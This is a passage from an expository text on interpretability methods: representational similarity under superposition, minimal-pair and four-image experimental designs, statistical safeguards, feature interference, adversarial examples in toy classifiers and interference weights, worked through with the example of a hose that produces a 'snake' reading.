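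Superposition causes a further problem when researchers use RSA to compare two networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write a state as *y* = *Az*, where *z* lists the strengths of the features and the columns of *A* are their directions. The matrix *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* then holds the dot product of each feature direction with every other. For two networks that encode the same features, and for features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, they prove that the RSA score is approximately

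tr(*G*₁*G*₂) / √(tr(*G*₁²) × tr(*G*₂²))

where tr means the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The strengths of the features have dropped out, and only the arrangement of their directions matters. If each network packs *n* features into *m* dimensions at random, with *m* much smaller than *n*, the score is about *m*/*n*. Two networks that both encode the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would therefore score only about 0.1. In simulations, pairs with identical features sometimes scored lower than pairs that shared only some features but packed them less tightly.

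In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found a similar effect when matching single neurons. If one network has a neuron for each feature and another mixes three features equally in each neuron, even the best match has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. Both groups tried to undo the mixing with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. When Liu and colleagues compared the vision models DINO and CLIP, the autoencoders raised the agreement for most pairs of models and layers. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier and found that agreement rose in a deep layer but fell in an intermediate one, perhaps because of the autoencoders' own errors.

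The theory assumes that features are uncorrelated and that the two networks arrange them independently, so it probably misestimates the size of the effect in real networks. Still, a low score between two models is weak evidence that one of them lacks a snake feature. The effect doesn't arise when comparing a hose and a snake in the same model, because both states use the same directions. The difficulty in that comparison is the overlap that contributed 3.6 to the dot product.

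### Minimal pairs

To isolate one feature, a researcher needs a *minimal pair*, which is two inputs that differ only in that feature. Linguists use the term for pairs of words such as "pat" and "bat", which differ in a single sound, and researchers who test language models have extended it to sentences. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "the dogs near the gate bark" than to "the dogs near the gate barks". Only the verb differs, so the difference in probability has to come from the verb.

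Several test sets use minimal pairs to test models that handle images. Li, Koh and Du (2024) used a number of them in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. Each case in Winoground has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. What'sUp has photographs that differ only in where one object is, such as to the left or right of a table. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both images right. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer would get half of the single images right but none of the pairs, while random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

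Researchers can also search for pairs that a particular model fails to separate. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues looked for visibly different images that CLIP embeds almost identically. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, but among the vision-language models (VLMs) only GPT-4V and Gemini got more than 25% of the pairs right. Larger CLIP models helped with only two of nine types of visual detail. VLMs built on CLIP tended to do badly on the same types of detail as CLIP, and Tong and colleagues suggested that the encoder could be a bottleneck.

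Li and colleagues showed that CLIP's encoder often preserves the difference between images that have very similar embeddings. According to the first version of their paper, *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, What'sUp photographs that differ in left and right have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in CLIP. CLIP got 1.9% of one set of these pairs right, while LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses the same encoder unchanged, got 93.2%.

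Part of the explanation is that the models use different vectors. CLIP compares a single summary vector per image with the caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, it got 8.7% of the left-right pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that had the patches. The VLMs' advantage over CLIP was smaller on a caption-matching version of Tong and colleagues' pairs, where CLIP got 14.0% right and three VLMs with its encoder got between 30.7% and 50.0%. Some of the details that distinguish those pairs may be missing from the encoder's output, or at least hard to extract from it.

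These pairs show blind spots of particular encoders. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP made it better at a related set of pairs. Researchers were still testing VLMs on the original 150 pairs in 2026, for example in *ESC*. But most CLIP-blind pairs aren't strict minimal pairs. Tong and colleagues selected them because they are far apart in DINOv2, so the two images may well differ in several respects. This makes the pairs useful for finding what a model misses, but less useful for tracing a change in a snake reading to one property of a hose.

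### Following one change through the layers

If a researcher records both members of a minimal pair at every layer, it becomes possible to see where the difference between them starts to matter. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this with 197 pairs, each consisting of a normal image and an edited one with a different correct count, such as an ostrich with a third leg. They asked the same question about both. At each layer, probes gave a score *s*, the support for the new count minus the support for the familiar one, and the model's output gave a corresponding score *t*. They then calculated two differences for each pair:

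*u* = *s*(edited) − *s*(normal)

*M* = *t*(edited) − *t*(normal)

A general preference for the familiar count cancels out if it affects both images equally. So *u* measures how far the edit moved the internal state, and *M* measures how far the edit moved the output.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether pairs with a large *u* also had a large *M*. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an increase of one standard deviation in *u* was associated with an increase of only 0.123 in *M* in layers 12 to 23, but 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. In two other models, the relation was also weak in the early and middle layers and strong in the late ones, although the change came at different depths. A raised snake reading in a middle layer might therefore have little to do with the model's later output about the hose.

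Which layers the difference matters in also depends on the position examined. Zhou and colleagues examined the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) instead swapped the states at the image positions, using images that differed in exactly one attribute, and found that simple recognition depended mainly on the early layers. These results are compatible if the model moves the relevant information from the image positions to the text positions before the later layers.

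Another kind of minimal pair keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to recognise dog breeds from the state at the last position, always with the question "Does this image show an animal?" They then tested the probes on new images with a slightly different question. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" hardly affected the probes' accuracy in layers 1 to 4 but lowered it by about 40% at layer 13. Accuracy recovered in the later layers, but it stayed low when they replaced "animal" with "plane", which changes the correct answer to "no". When the question asked for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no", accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined.

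Yu and Lee interpret this as a sequence of stages in which the model takes in the image, combines it with the wording, reaches a decision and puts the decision into the required format. Qwen2-VL had the same stages, but the first took up fewer layers. However, the probes were trained on only one question, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the breed is less readable or that the new wording shifted the states to a region where the old probe no longer works. For the hose, either possibility is a good reason to use exactly the same prompt with every image, because even changing a verb without changing the meaning can change a reading a lot.

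### A four-image design

If a coiled hose has a higher snake reading than the same hose laid straight, coiling raises the reading. But this could be because "coiled" overlaps with "snake", or because the coils make the model treat the hose as a possible snake. A design with four images can rule out the simplest version of the overlap explanation. It varies two properties, posture and surface pattern, in every combination. The readings here are invented dot products with a snake direction:

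| | Straight | Coiled | Effect of coiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hose | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Scale-patterned hose | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

On a purely additive account, coiling and the pattern each contribute a fixed amount to the reading, whatever else is in the picture. Overlap between fixed feature directions works this way as long as the features' strengths don't depend on each other. Coiling adds 1.2 to the plain hose and the pattern adds 0.4 to the straight one, so the coiled, patterned hose should have a reading of 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.1. Its actual reading is 4.1. The difference is the *interaction*:

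(4.1 − 1.9) − (2.7 − 1.5) = 1.0

The additive account can't explain this 1.0. It could explain everything else in the table, so the design gives no reason to attribute the other increases to "snake". A zero interaction wouldn't show that "snake" is absent, because the coils and the scales might each add some real evidence for a snake.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) used a similar difference of differences in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They recoloured one of two objects in a photograph and compared the effect on a question about that object with the effect on a question about the other one. They point out that the subtraction removes a shared shift only if it is equally large in both cases, so they report both effects as well as the difference. For the hose, too, it is better to report the two effects, 1.2 and 2.2, than just their difference of 1.0. The difference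 would also be 1.0 if coiling had lowered the reading of the plain hose by 1.0 and left that of the patterned hose unchanged, but that result would mean something quite different.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale of the readings. If a probe turns the four numbers into probabilities with the function σ, they become 0.818, 0.937, 0.870 and 0.984. Coiling then adds 0.119 to the plain hose and 0.114 to the patterned one, so the interaction almost disappears. The patterned hose starts closer to the maximum probability of 1 and has less room to rise. Cosines have a related problem, because they divide each reading by the length of its own state, and these lengths can differ. The additive account makes its prediction about dot products, so the test should use dot products.

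A positive interaction can have other explanations. The network might have a separate feature for "coiled and patterned", which would also be useful for recognising rugs and ropes, and the direction for this feature might overlap with that of "snake". If the dot product of the two directions is 0.5 and the coiled, patterned hose activates the feature at a strength of 2, the snake reading rises by 1.0 even though the amount of "snake" is zero. Alternatively, the pattern might make the coils easier to see, so that the state contains more "coiled", which raises the snake reading through its ordinary overlap with "snake". A researcher can test the second explanation by taking a reading for "coiled" on the same four images. If that reading shows no interaction, clearer coils are an unlikely explanation.

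To test for a "coiled and patterned" feature, one can add a hose with a pattern about as unusual as scales but not snake-like, such as a chequerboard. If coiling adds 2.1 to the chequered hose's reading, nearly all of the interaction occurs without scales, and a "coiled and patterned" feature becomes a good explanation. If coiling adds only 1.3, most of the interaction depends on the scales. This control also helps test whether the model responds to anything odd, since an object as strange as a scaled hose may alter many readings at once.

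Someone could still propose a feature for "coiled and scaled". The more of a snake's properties such a feature includes, the less it differs from "snake", and at some point readings alone won't distinguish the two.

### Safeguards

The snake direction should come from photographs that contain no hoses, because a probe trained with hoses as negative examples can miss "snake" in a hose, as in the earlier example. Hoses are then a *held-out category*, one that plays no part in finding the direction. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* describes estimating the direction for a colour or shape by averaging the states of all objects that have it, then subtracting the average state of all objects. The experiment used 1,000 images with no text before them, so no question could have influenced the directions. A researcher could do the same with snakes or train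 a probe, leaving out hoses in both cases.

The layer should be chosen with the same care, because if all 36 layers of a model are tested, about two would be expected to pass a 5% significance test by chance even if there were no interaction. It is better to choose the layer using one group of hoses and measure the interaction using another. Du and colleagues fixed some of their predictions before testing them and called the rest of their analyses exploratory, so readers can judge the two differently.

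One hose is not enough to estimate the interaction. Suppose that it averages 1.0 over several hoses, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With four hoses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.4, which is too wide to show whether the interaction is positive or negative. With 20, it runs from about 0.3 to 1.7. Photographing each of four hoses from ten angles doesn't solve this, because pictures of the same hose tend to share its peculiarities. Treating the results as 40 independent cases would wrongly narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 1.5. Du and colleagues had 256 questions about 64 photographs, and avoided this mistake by counting the photographs as the cases.

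Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Ponde and colleagues used it to check whether hateful tweets and other tweets differed in how their states spread around the average. They reassigned the labels at random 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the real difference was 0.416, and shuffled labels produced one at least as large about 2.5% of the time (*p* = 0.025). BERT-large had a larger difference, 0.492, but the evidence was weaker because shuffled labels matched or exceeded it about 13% of the time (*p* = 0.130).

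In the four-image design, exchanging the labels "coiled" and "straight" for a hose reverses the sign of its interaction. The researcher can repeatedly choose at random whether to exchange each hose's labels, and count how often the average interaction reaches 1.0. Four hoses have only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. Twenty hoses have more than a million combinations.

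Editing software that paints scales on a hose may also leave blurred edges or odd lighting, and a network could respond to those. Du and colleagues used masks to restrict each recolouring to one object. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* reports a study in which people could reliably see the intended differences between the paired images. That is necessary, but it doesn't rule out unintended differences that people overlook. High similarity scores don't rule them out either, since a small artefact barely changes an average over the whole image.

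A more direct check is to train a classifier to distinguish edited from unedited photographs of unrelated objects and then apply it to the four hoses. If it rates the coiled, patterned hose as more heavily edited than the others, the interaction may come from the editing. The researcher can reduce this risk by editing all four images with the same software, for instance by repainting the plain hoses in a plain colour. It would be better still to avoid editing by photographing a real hose with and without a printed sleeve.

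## Superposition and interference between features

Even a well-designed comparison doesn't show whether the snake reading comes from the "snake" feature or from interference, which is the part of a reading caused by other features with overlapping directions. Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, because a network with more features than dimensions can't put all the features' directions at right angles to each other.

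### How an absent feature gets a positive reading

Suppose again that a state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Let every direction *v* have length 1, and call the strengths coefficients, written *a*. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so taking the dot product of the state with the direction for feature *j* gives

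reading for *j* = *a*ⱼ + the sum of *a*ᵢ × cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) over every other feature *i*.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) splits a feature's reading into the feature's own strength and interference from other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for anything in the state that the listed features don't account for.

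A new set of invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let the hose photograph have coefficients of 5 for "hose", 3 for "coiled" and 0 for "snake". Let the cosines be 0.3 between "hose" and "snake", 0.4 between "coiled" and "snake", and 0.2 between "hose" and "coiled". The snake reading is then

0 + 5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.7.

A state with a snake coefficient of 2.7 and nothing else has exactly the same snake reading, although its other readings are quite different:

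| State (invented) | Hose reading | Coiled reading | Snake reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose 5, coiled 3, snake 0 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Snake 2.7 and nothing else | 0.81 | 1.08 | 2.7 |

The three readings of the hose photograph give three equations for the three coefficients:

- hose + 0.2 × coiled + 0.3 × snake = 5.6
- 0.2 × hose + coiled + 0.4 × snake = 4.0
- 0.3 × hose + 0.4 × coiled + snake = 2.7

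Their only solution is 5, 3 and 0, so solving for all three features together removes the interference. But this works only if the list of features is complete. A researcher who leaves out "hose" and solves for the other two gets a snake coefficient of (2.7 − 0.4 × 4.0) / (1 − 0.4²) = 1.31, even though the picture contains no snake.

When features outnumber dimensions, even a complete list of their directions isn't enough to determine their coefficients from the state. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another. These directions add up to zero, so raising all three coefficients by the same amount leaves the state unchanged. If they encode "hose", "coiled" and "snake", then coefficients of 5, 3 and 0 produce the same state as 6, 4 and 1. No method can tell from that state which set of coefficients the picture had.

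An assumption about how many features are active can restore a single answer. If the researcher assumes that no coefficient is negative and that at least one of the three is zero, the only possible coefficients are 5, 3 and 0. But the answer then depends on the assumption. If a picture's true coefficients were 6, 4 and 1, the researcher would still get 5, 3 and 0 and would miss the snake.

For larger numbers of features, the relevant mathematics is *compressed sensing*, the recovery of a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. According to Shi and colleagues, a method that looks for a sparse explanation of each state needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of features active at once. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.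 Both results ignore logarithmic factors and assume suitably arranged directions, which a trained network may not have.

A shortage of dimensions forces only small overlaps. If *n* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))).

Stevinson and colleagues mention the image classifier ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. The formula gives 0.03 for this case. Even random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.04. Many such small overlaps can still add up. With 100 active features of strength 3, random overlaps would scatter the snake reading around its true value, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. But a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 between two particular features needs an explanation besides crowding.

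### Why a network accepts interference

Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to find out when training produces superposition. Each input is a list *x* of *n* artificial features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, called its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

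*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, which the network uses both to encode the features and to read them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* contains a constant, or bias, for each feature. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by the importance the researchers give each feature.

Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from superposition. Given 20 features and five dimensions, it encodes the five most important features at right angles and drops the others. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as features are usually active. As they become sparser, it begins to encode additional features along overlapping directions, starting with pairs that point in opposite directions, so that a positive number stands for one feature and a negative number for the other. Five equally important features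 in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five rarer, the others moved closer to it. If real networks behave similarly, a category that is rare in the training data, as snakes may well be, would lie closer to other features and have more interference from them.

The pentagon shows how the ReLU filters interference. If one feature is active with a value of 1, its own reading is 1. The other readings equal the cosines between the directions, which are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones too, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The network compensates by lengthening its directions slightly.

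This filter can fail badly when two features are active at once. Suppose that "snake" lies between "hose" and "coiled" in the pentagon, and that a picture has a value of 1 for both "hose" and "coiled". Those two features partly cancel, leaving each with a reading of 0.19, but both raise the "snake" reading, to 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the network's output is 0.31 for "snake", which the picture lacks, and 0 for every other feature, including "hose" and "coiled".

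Sparsity makes such failures rare. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs. But many hoses in real photographs are coiled, so this arrangement would fail more often and training would probably avoid it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

Whether interference hides a feature also depends on the decoder used to read the state. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two features share a single dimension in opposite directions. Each is either present, with a value of 1, or absent. If each is present 5% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can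 recover it well enough despite the overlap, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. A linear probe for "snake" could therefore do poorly at a layer from which the network recovers "snake" almost perfectly.

### Incidental and structural overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why features may share dimensions. *Incidental interference* comes from reusing dimensions for features that rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". *Structural interference* reflects a relation between the features. For instance, a network might encode the days of the week in shared dimensions so that it can use their order.

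Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Features within a group overlap, with cosines of −0.5 in the triangle and −1 on the line, while every cosine between the groups is 0. A method that returns five separate directions doesn't describe this grouping. Ivanov and colleagues recover it from the matrix *F* = *WW*ᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. In the example, *F* stretches the plane by a factor of 1.5 and the line by a factor of 2, and two features interfere only if both have components in the plane or both have components along the line. This method identifies which features interfere, but showing that the reason is structural also requires evidence about the data.

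Some evidence comes from image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. They put a narrow layer just before the output, where each class has its own direction, and trained five networks from different random starting points. With only two dimensions for the ten classes, the average cosine was 0.61, ignoring signs, and the patterns of overlap in different networks correlated at 0.99. Similar classes tended to be close, for example cats and dogs. With ten dimensions, there was room for every class to have a direction at right angles to the others. The average cosine fell to 0.12, but the patterns still correlated at 0.80. Since the same overlaps keep recurring when there is enough room, they probably reflect similarities in the data. (Training can leave some dimensions almost unused, so crowding may still explain part of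 this.)

Overlap can even help when features often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this *constructive interference* and argues that it explains why features with related meanings form clusters in language models. For example, an invented network encodes "coiled" and "snake" along the same direction, each with a length of 0.707. If a picture has one unit of each, the state has a length of 1.414, and the snake reading is 0.707 × 1.414 = 1, which is correct, with half of it coming from "coiled". A coiled hose has one unit of "coiled" and no "snake", so the overlap gives it a snake reading of 0.5 when the correct value is 0. According to the paper, constructive interference and filtering by a ReLU can coexist in the same model, even for the same feature.

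Co-occurrence could explain an overlap between "coiled" and "snake", but shared appearance is a more plausible explanation for one between "hose" and "snake", which seldom appear in the same photograph. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, suppose that both directions contain 0.548 units of a "tube-shaped" direction and have nothing else in common. Their cosine is then 0.548² = 0.3. The hose's 5 units of "hose" include 2.74 units of "tube-shaped", which account for everything that "hose" adds to the snake reading, 2.74 × 0.548 = 1.5. If a researcher adds "tube-shaped" to the list of features, this interference becomes a shared feature, so whether part of a reading counts as interference depends partly on which features are on the list.

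### How often an overlap matters

A cosine doesn't show how often two features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the *effective interference* between two features as

*I* = ρ × π × *M*.

Here ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and *M* is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs. Invented values show how much this can differ from the cosine alone:

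| Pair (invented) | Cosine | Active together | Average product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coiled and snake | 0.4 | 1% of inputs | 8 | 0.032 |
| Hose and snake | 0.3 | 0.01% of inputs | 10 | 0.0003 |

The cosines are similar, but the effective interference is over 100 times larger for "coiled" and "snake". Two pairs can also have the same effective interference if one has frequent weak interactions and the other has rare strong ones.

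Costa and Tolooshams tested their measure on sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries that the next section describes. They trained four types, each with 16,384 features, on states from one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. During training, the overall overlap between directions increased, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training apparently separated the features that were active together without separating the whole dictionary. They found similar patterns in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits.

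The autoencoders didn't remove all interference between features that were active together. In those that could learn separate directions for reading and reconstruction, positive and negative interactions between features together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed states. Features that were often active together still had overlapping reconstruction directions, but the reading for one hardly responded to the other. The reconstruction directions for "coiled" and "snake" can therefore have a large cosine even if the autoencoder reads the two features almost independently.

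Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference constructive and negative effective interference destructive, but the sign doesn't show whether the interference helps or harms the reconstruction. Suppose two features with a cosine of 0.5 each have a coefficient of 1. Their effective interference is +0.5, whatever the real state is. The reconstruction is perfect if the real state is the sum of their two directions, but has a squared error of 1 if the real state contains only one of them.

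Another limit of the measure is that it counts only inputs on which both features are active. The hose photograph has a snake coefficient of 0, so it adds nothing to the effective interference between "hose" and "snake", even though "hose" adds 1.5 to the snake reading. Low effective interference therefore doesn't rule out false readings for an absent feature.

### Adversarial examples

Interference may cause errors by the network as well as mislead the researcher. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Stevinson and colleagues studied how such alterations exploit superposition.

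In one toy task, each class has its own input values, which serve as evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it chooses a class. Recomputing the correct class after every alteration to the input shows whether an attack caused a mistake or changed the correct class.

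The most efficient attack from a class *s* to a class *t* provably changes each input value in proportion to the dot product of its direction with *w*ₜ − *w*ₛ, the difference between the directions of the two classes. The attack therefore also alters evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with that difference. A standard attack method, which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's error, found nearly the same alterations. Their average cosine with the predicted optimum was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random alterations. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

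The arrangement of directions also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. The share of attacks that transferred was 5% with independent inputs and 33% with inputs that were active in pairs. It reached 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a circle, because separately trained networks then arrived at nearly the same arrangement.

Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments and found the same main patterns, although some numbers differed considerably. With six classes in two dimensions, their networks classified 50.4% of attacked inputs correctly, compared with 31.0% in the original work, which they attribute to longer training. They also found that features that were often active together stayed nearly at right angles to each other when there were enough dimensions, but collapsed towards a shared direction when dimensions were scarce.

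In the image classifiers, an attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". Overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects with an average correlation of 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Even without a narrow layer, stronger *weight decay* (a common training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

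Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The attacks combine features in ways that natural photographs don't, so these results don't establish that interference causes mistakes about ordinary hoses. They do show that interference can affect the output as though a feature were present. If a hose raises the model's probability for the word "snake", interference could be the reason, so the researcher still has to show that the "snake" feature was active in the model's internal state.

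### Interference weights

Interference also affects the connections between layers. A *virtual weight* is a calculated measure of how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. When both layers encode many features in few dimensions, the virtual weights all depend on the same limited number of dimensions, so training can't adjust each one separately. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that some virtual weights are therefore essentially noise, which doesn't improve the network's predictions and may make them worse. They call these *interference weights* and describe their results as very preliminary.

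Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the model usually outweigh this connection, so it has little effect.

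Researchers expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one affected its output. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effects increased the model's average prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats (units of information), and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. The loss at the end of training was about 3.3 nats. But the remaining network was still complex. In a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6% improved the predictions on average, or well over 100 million connections in the whole model.

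An interference weight is a property of the network, whereas interference in a state is part of the reading for a particular input. An interference weight could connect "hose" in one layer to "snake" in the next, even though the connection serves no purpose. The hose would then have a snake coefficient of 0 in the earlier layer and a positive one in the later layer. A large virtual weight from "coiled" to "snake" doesn't by itself show that the model uses coiling to recognise snakes, because Turner and colleagues found that a large weight can have almost no effect.

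### Error of measurement, or encoded similarity?

If the directions for "hose" and "snake" overlap because hoses and snakes look alike, it is debatable whether the part of the snake reading that comes from this overlap is a mistake.

One answer is that the reading of 2.7 for "snake" is a measurement error and reveals nothing about how the model interprets the hose. The researcher wanted to know whether the state contains "snake", and in the worked example its coefficient is exactly 0. The dot product gives 2.7 only because it doesn't correct for the other features. A network may make that correction itself, as the toy models do when a bias and a ReLU remove small readings.

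The opposite answer is that the overlap encodes similarity. If the direction for "hose" is closer to the direction for "snake" than to the one for "teapot", this arrangement carries information about how the three relate, just as a circular arrangement does for weekdays. Ivanov and colleagues regard such geometry as a meaningful representation of relations between concepts, which a list of separate directions leaves out. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that a method looking for separate directions may treat the merging of correlated properties as a failure.

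The choice between these answers should depend on what the later layers do with the overlap. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts 3 from the snake reading and replaces a negative result with zero. A picture with a snake coefficient of 5 and no other features activates the unit at 2, and the hose, with its reading of 2.7, doesn't activate it. If the unit subtracts only 1, the snake activates it at 4 and the hose at 1.7. The original states are the same in both cases, but the overlap is harmless noise with the higher threshold and affects later processing with the lower one. This agrees with Mallory's argument, described earlier, that relations between states represent something only if the network has an operation that exploits them.

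With the lower threshold, it is reasonable to say that the network represents the hose as somewhat like a snake, even though "snake" was inactive in the original state, with a coefficient of 0. If the unit's output of 1.7 then feeds into the snake direction of the next layer, the hose acquires a nonzero snake coefficient there. Because interference at one layer can become an active feature at the next, a researcher has to test each layer separately.

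### Tests for interference

Interference can be predicted numerically because it depends only on the other features' coefficients and their cosines with "snake". A researcher can estimate the coefficients for many hoses, solving for all the features together, and check how the snake reading varies with them. If interference is the only source, the reading should rise by 0.3 for each extra unit of "hose" and by 0.4 for each extra unit of "coiled". The cosines fix these slopes in advance, so the researcher can't adjust them to fit the data. If the average reading is 3.5 but the predicted average is 2.7, the remaining 0.8 must come from something else.

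This source could be "snake" or a feature the researcher left out, like "hose" in the earlier calculation. The four-image design requires no cosines to check whether the effects of coiling and pattern add up, but it does not detect purely additive interference. Using both the calculation and the four-image design gives a better test, since a result that exceeds the predicted interference and also shows an interaction is harder to explain by a single missing feature.

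A real snake coefficient should also affect other readings. Suppose that "lizard" has a cosine of 0.5 with "snake" and is at right angles to "hose" and "coiled". If the hose's snake reading of 2.7 came from a real snake coefficient, the lizard reading would be 1.35. If it came only from "hose" and "coiled", the lizard reading would be 0. Using several such features is safer, because any one of them may overlap with something else in the picture.

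A snake reading that comes from a competing interpretation should fall when the hose becomes easier to recognise, whereas one that comes from interference should rise. For example, if a brass nozzle comes into view and the hose coefficient rises from 5 to 6, interference alone would raise the snake reading from 2.7 to 3.0. If the reading drops while the hose and coiled coefficients stay the same or rise, that is strong evidence against interference from those two features. A rise is less informative, because a clearer hose might also activate more associated knowledge about snakes.

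Comparing separately trained networks helps detect incidental overlap. In the toy experiments by Olah and colleagues, the useful weights matched across two networks with different random starting points, but the interference weights did not. If the hose raises the snake reading in only one of ten such networks, incidental interference is a likely cause. A result that recurs in all ten is harder to interpret, because structural overlap would also recur, as it did in the image classifiers. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that interference patterns between seemingly unrelated features can be shared across language models.

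Different combinations of features can produce exactly the same state. In the plane, for example, the combination 5, 3 and 0 gives the same state as the combination 6, 4 and 1. No test on that state alone can distinguish them, and later layers can't either if that state is all they receive. The researcher then has to examine an earlier layer, where the two pictures may still have different states, or assume that one combination is more likely than the other.

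## Listing the features that are active in a state

A probe tests for a single feature that the researcher chose beforehand, so probing won't reveal "snake" in the model's state for a hose unless someone thinks to train a probe for "snake". Other methods start with the state and list the features active in it, so they can reveal a resemblance that nobody was looking for. The list may consist of words, pictures or entries in a learned dictionary.

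### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the states from one layer of a larger network. It turns each state into a short list of active features, then approximately rebuilds the state from that list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that year.

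The *encoder* has a reading direction *e*ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ for each entry in its dictionary. It takes the dot product of the state *h* with each reading direction and adds the bias. A *sparsifying step* then sets most of the results to zero. In these SAEs it is a ReLU, so the coefficient of entry *i* is

*a*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

The *decoder* multiplies each coefficient by an output direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector *c*:

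*h*′ = *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

loss = |*h* − *h*′|² + λ(*a*₁|*d*₁| + *a*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the lengths |*d*ᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to compensate.

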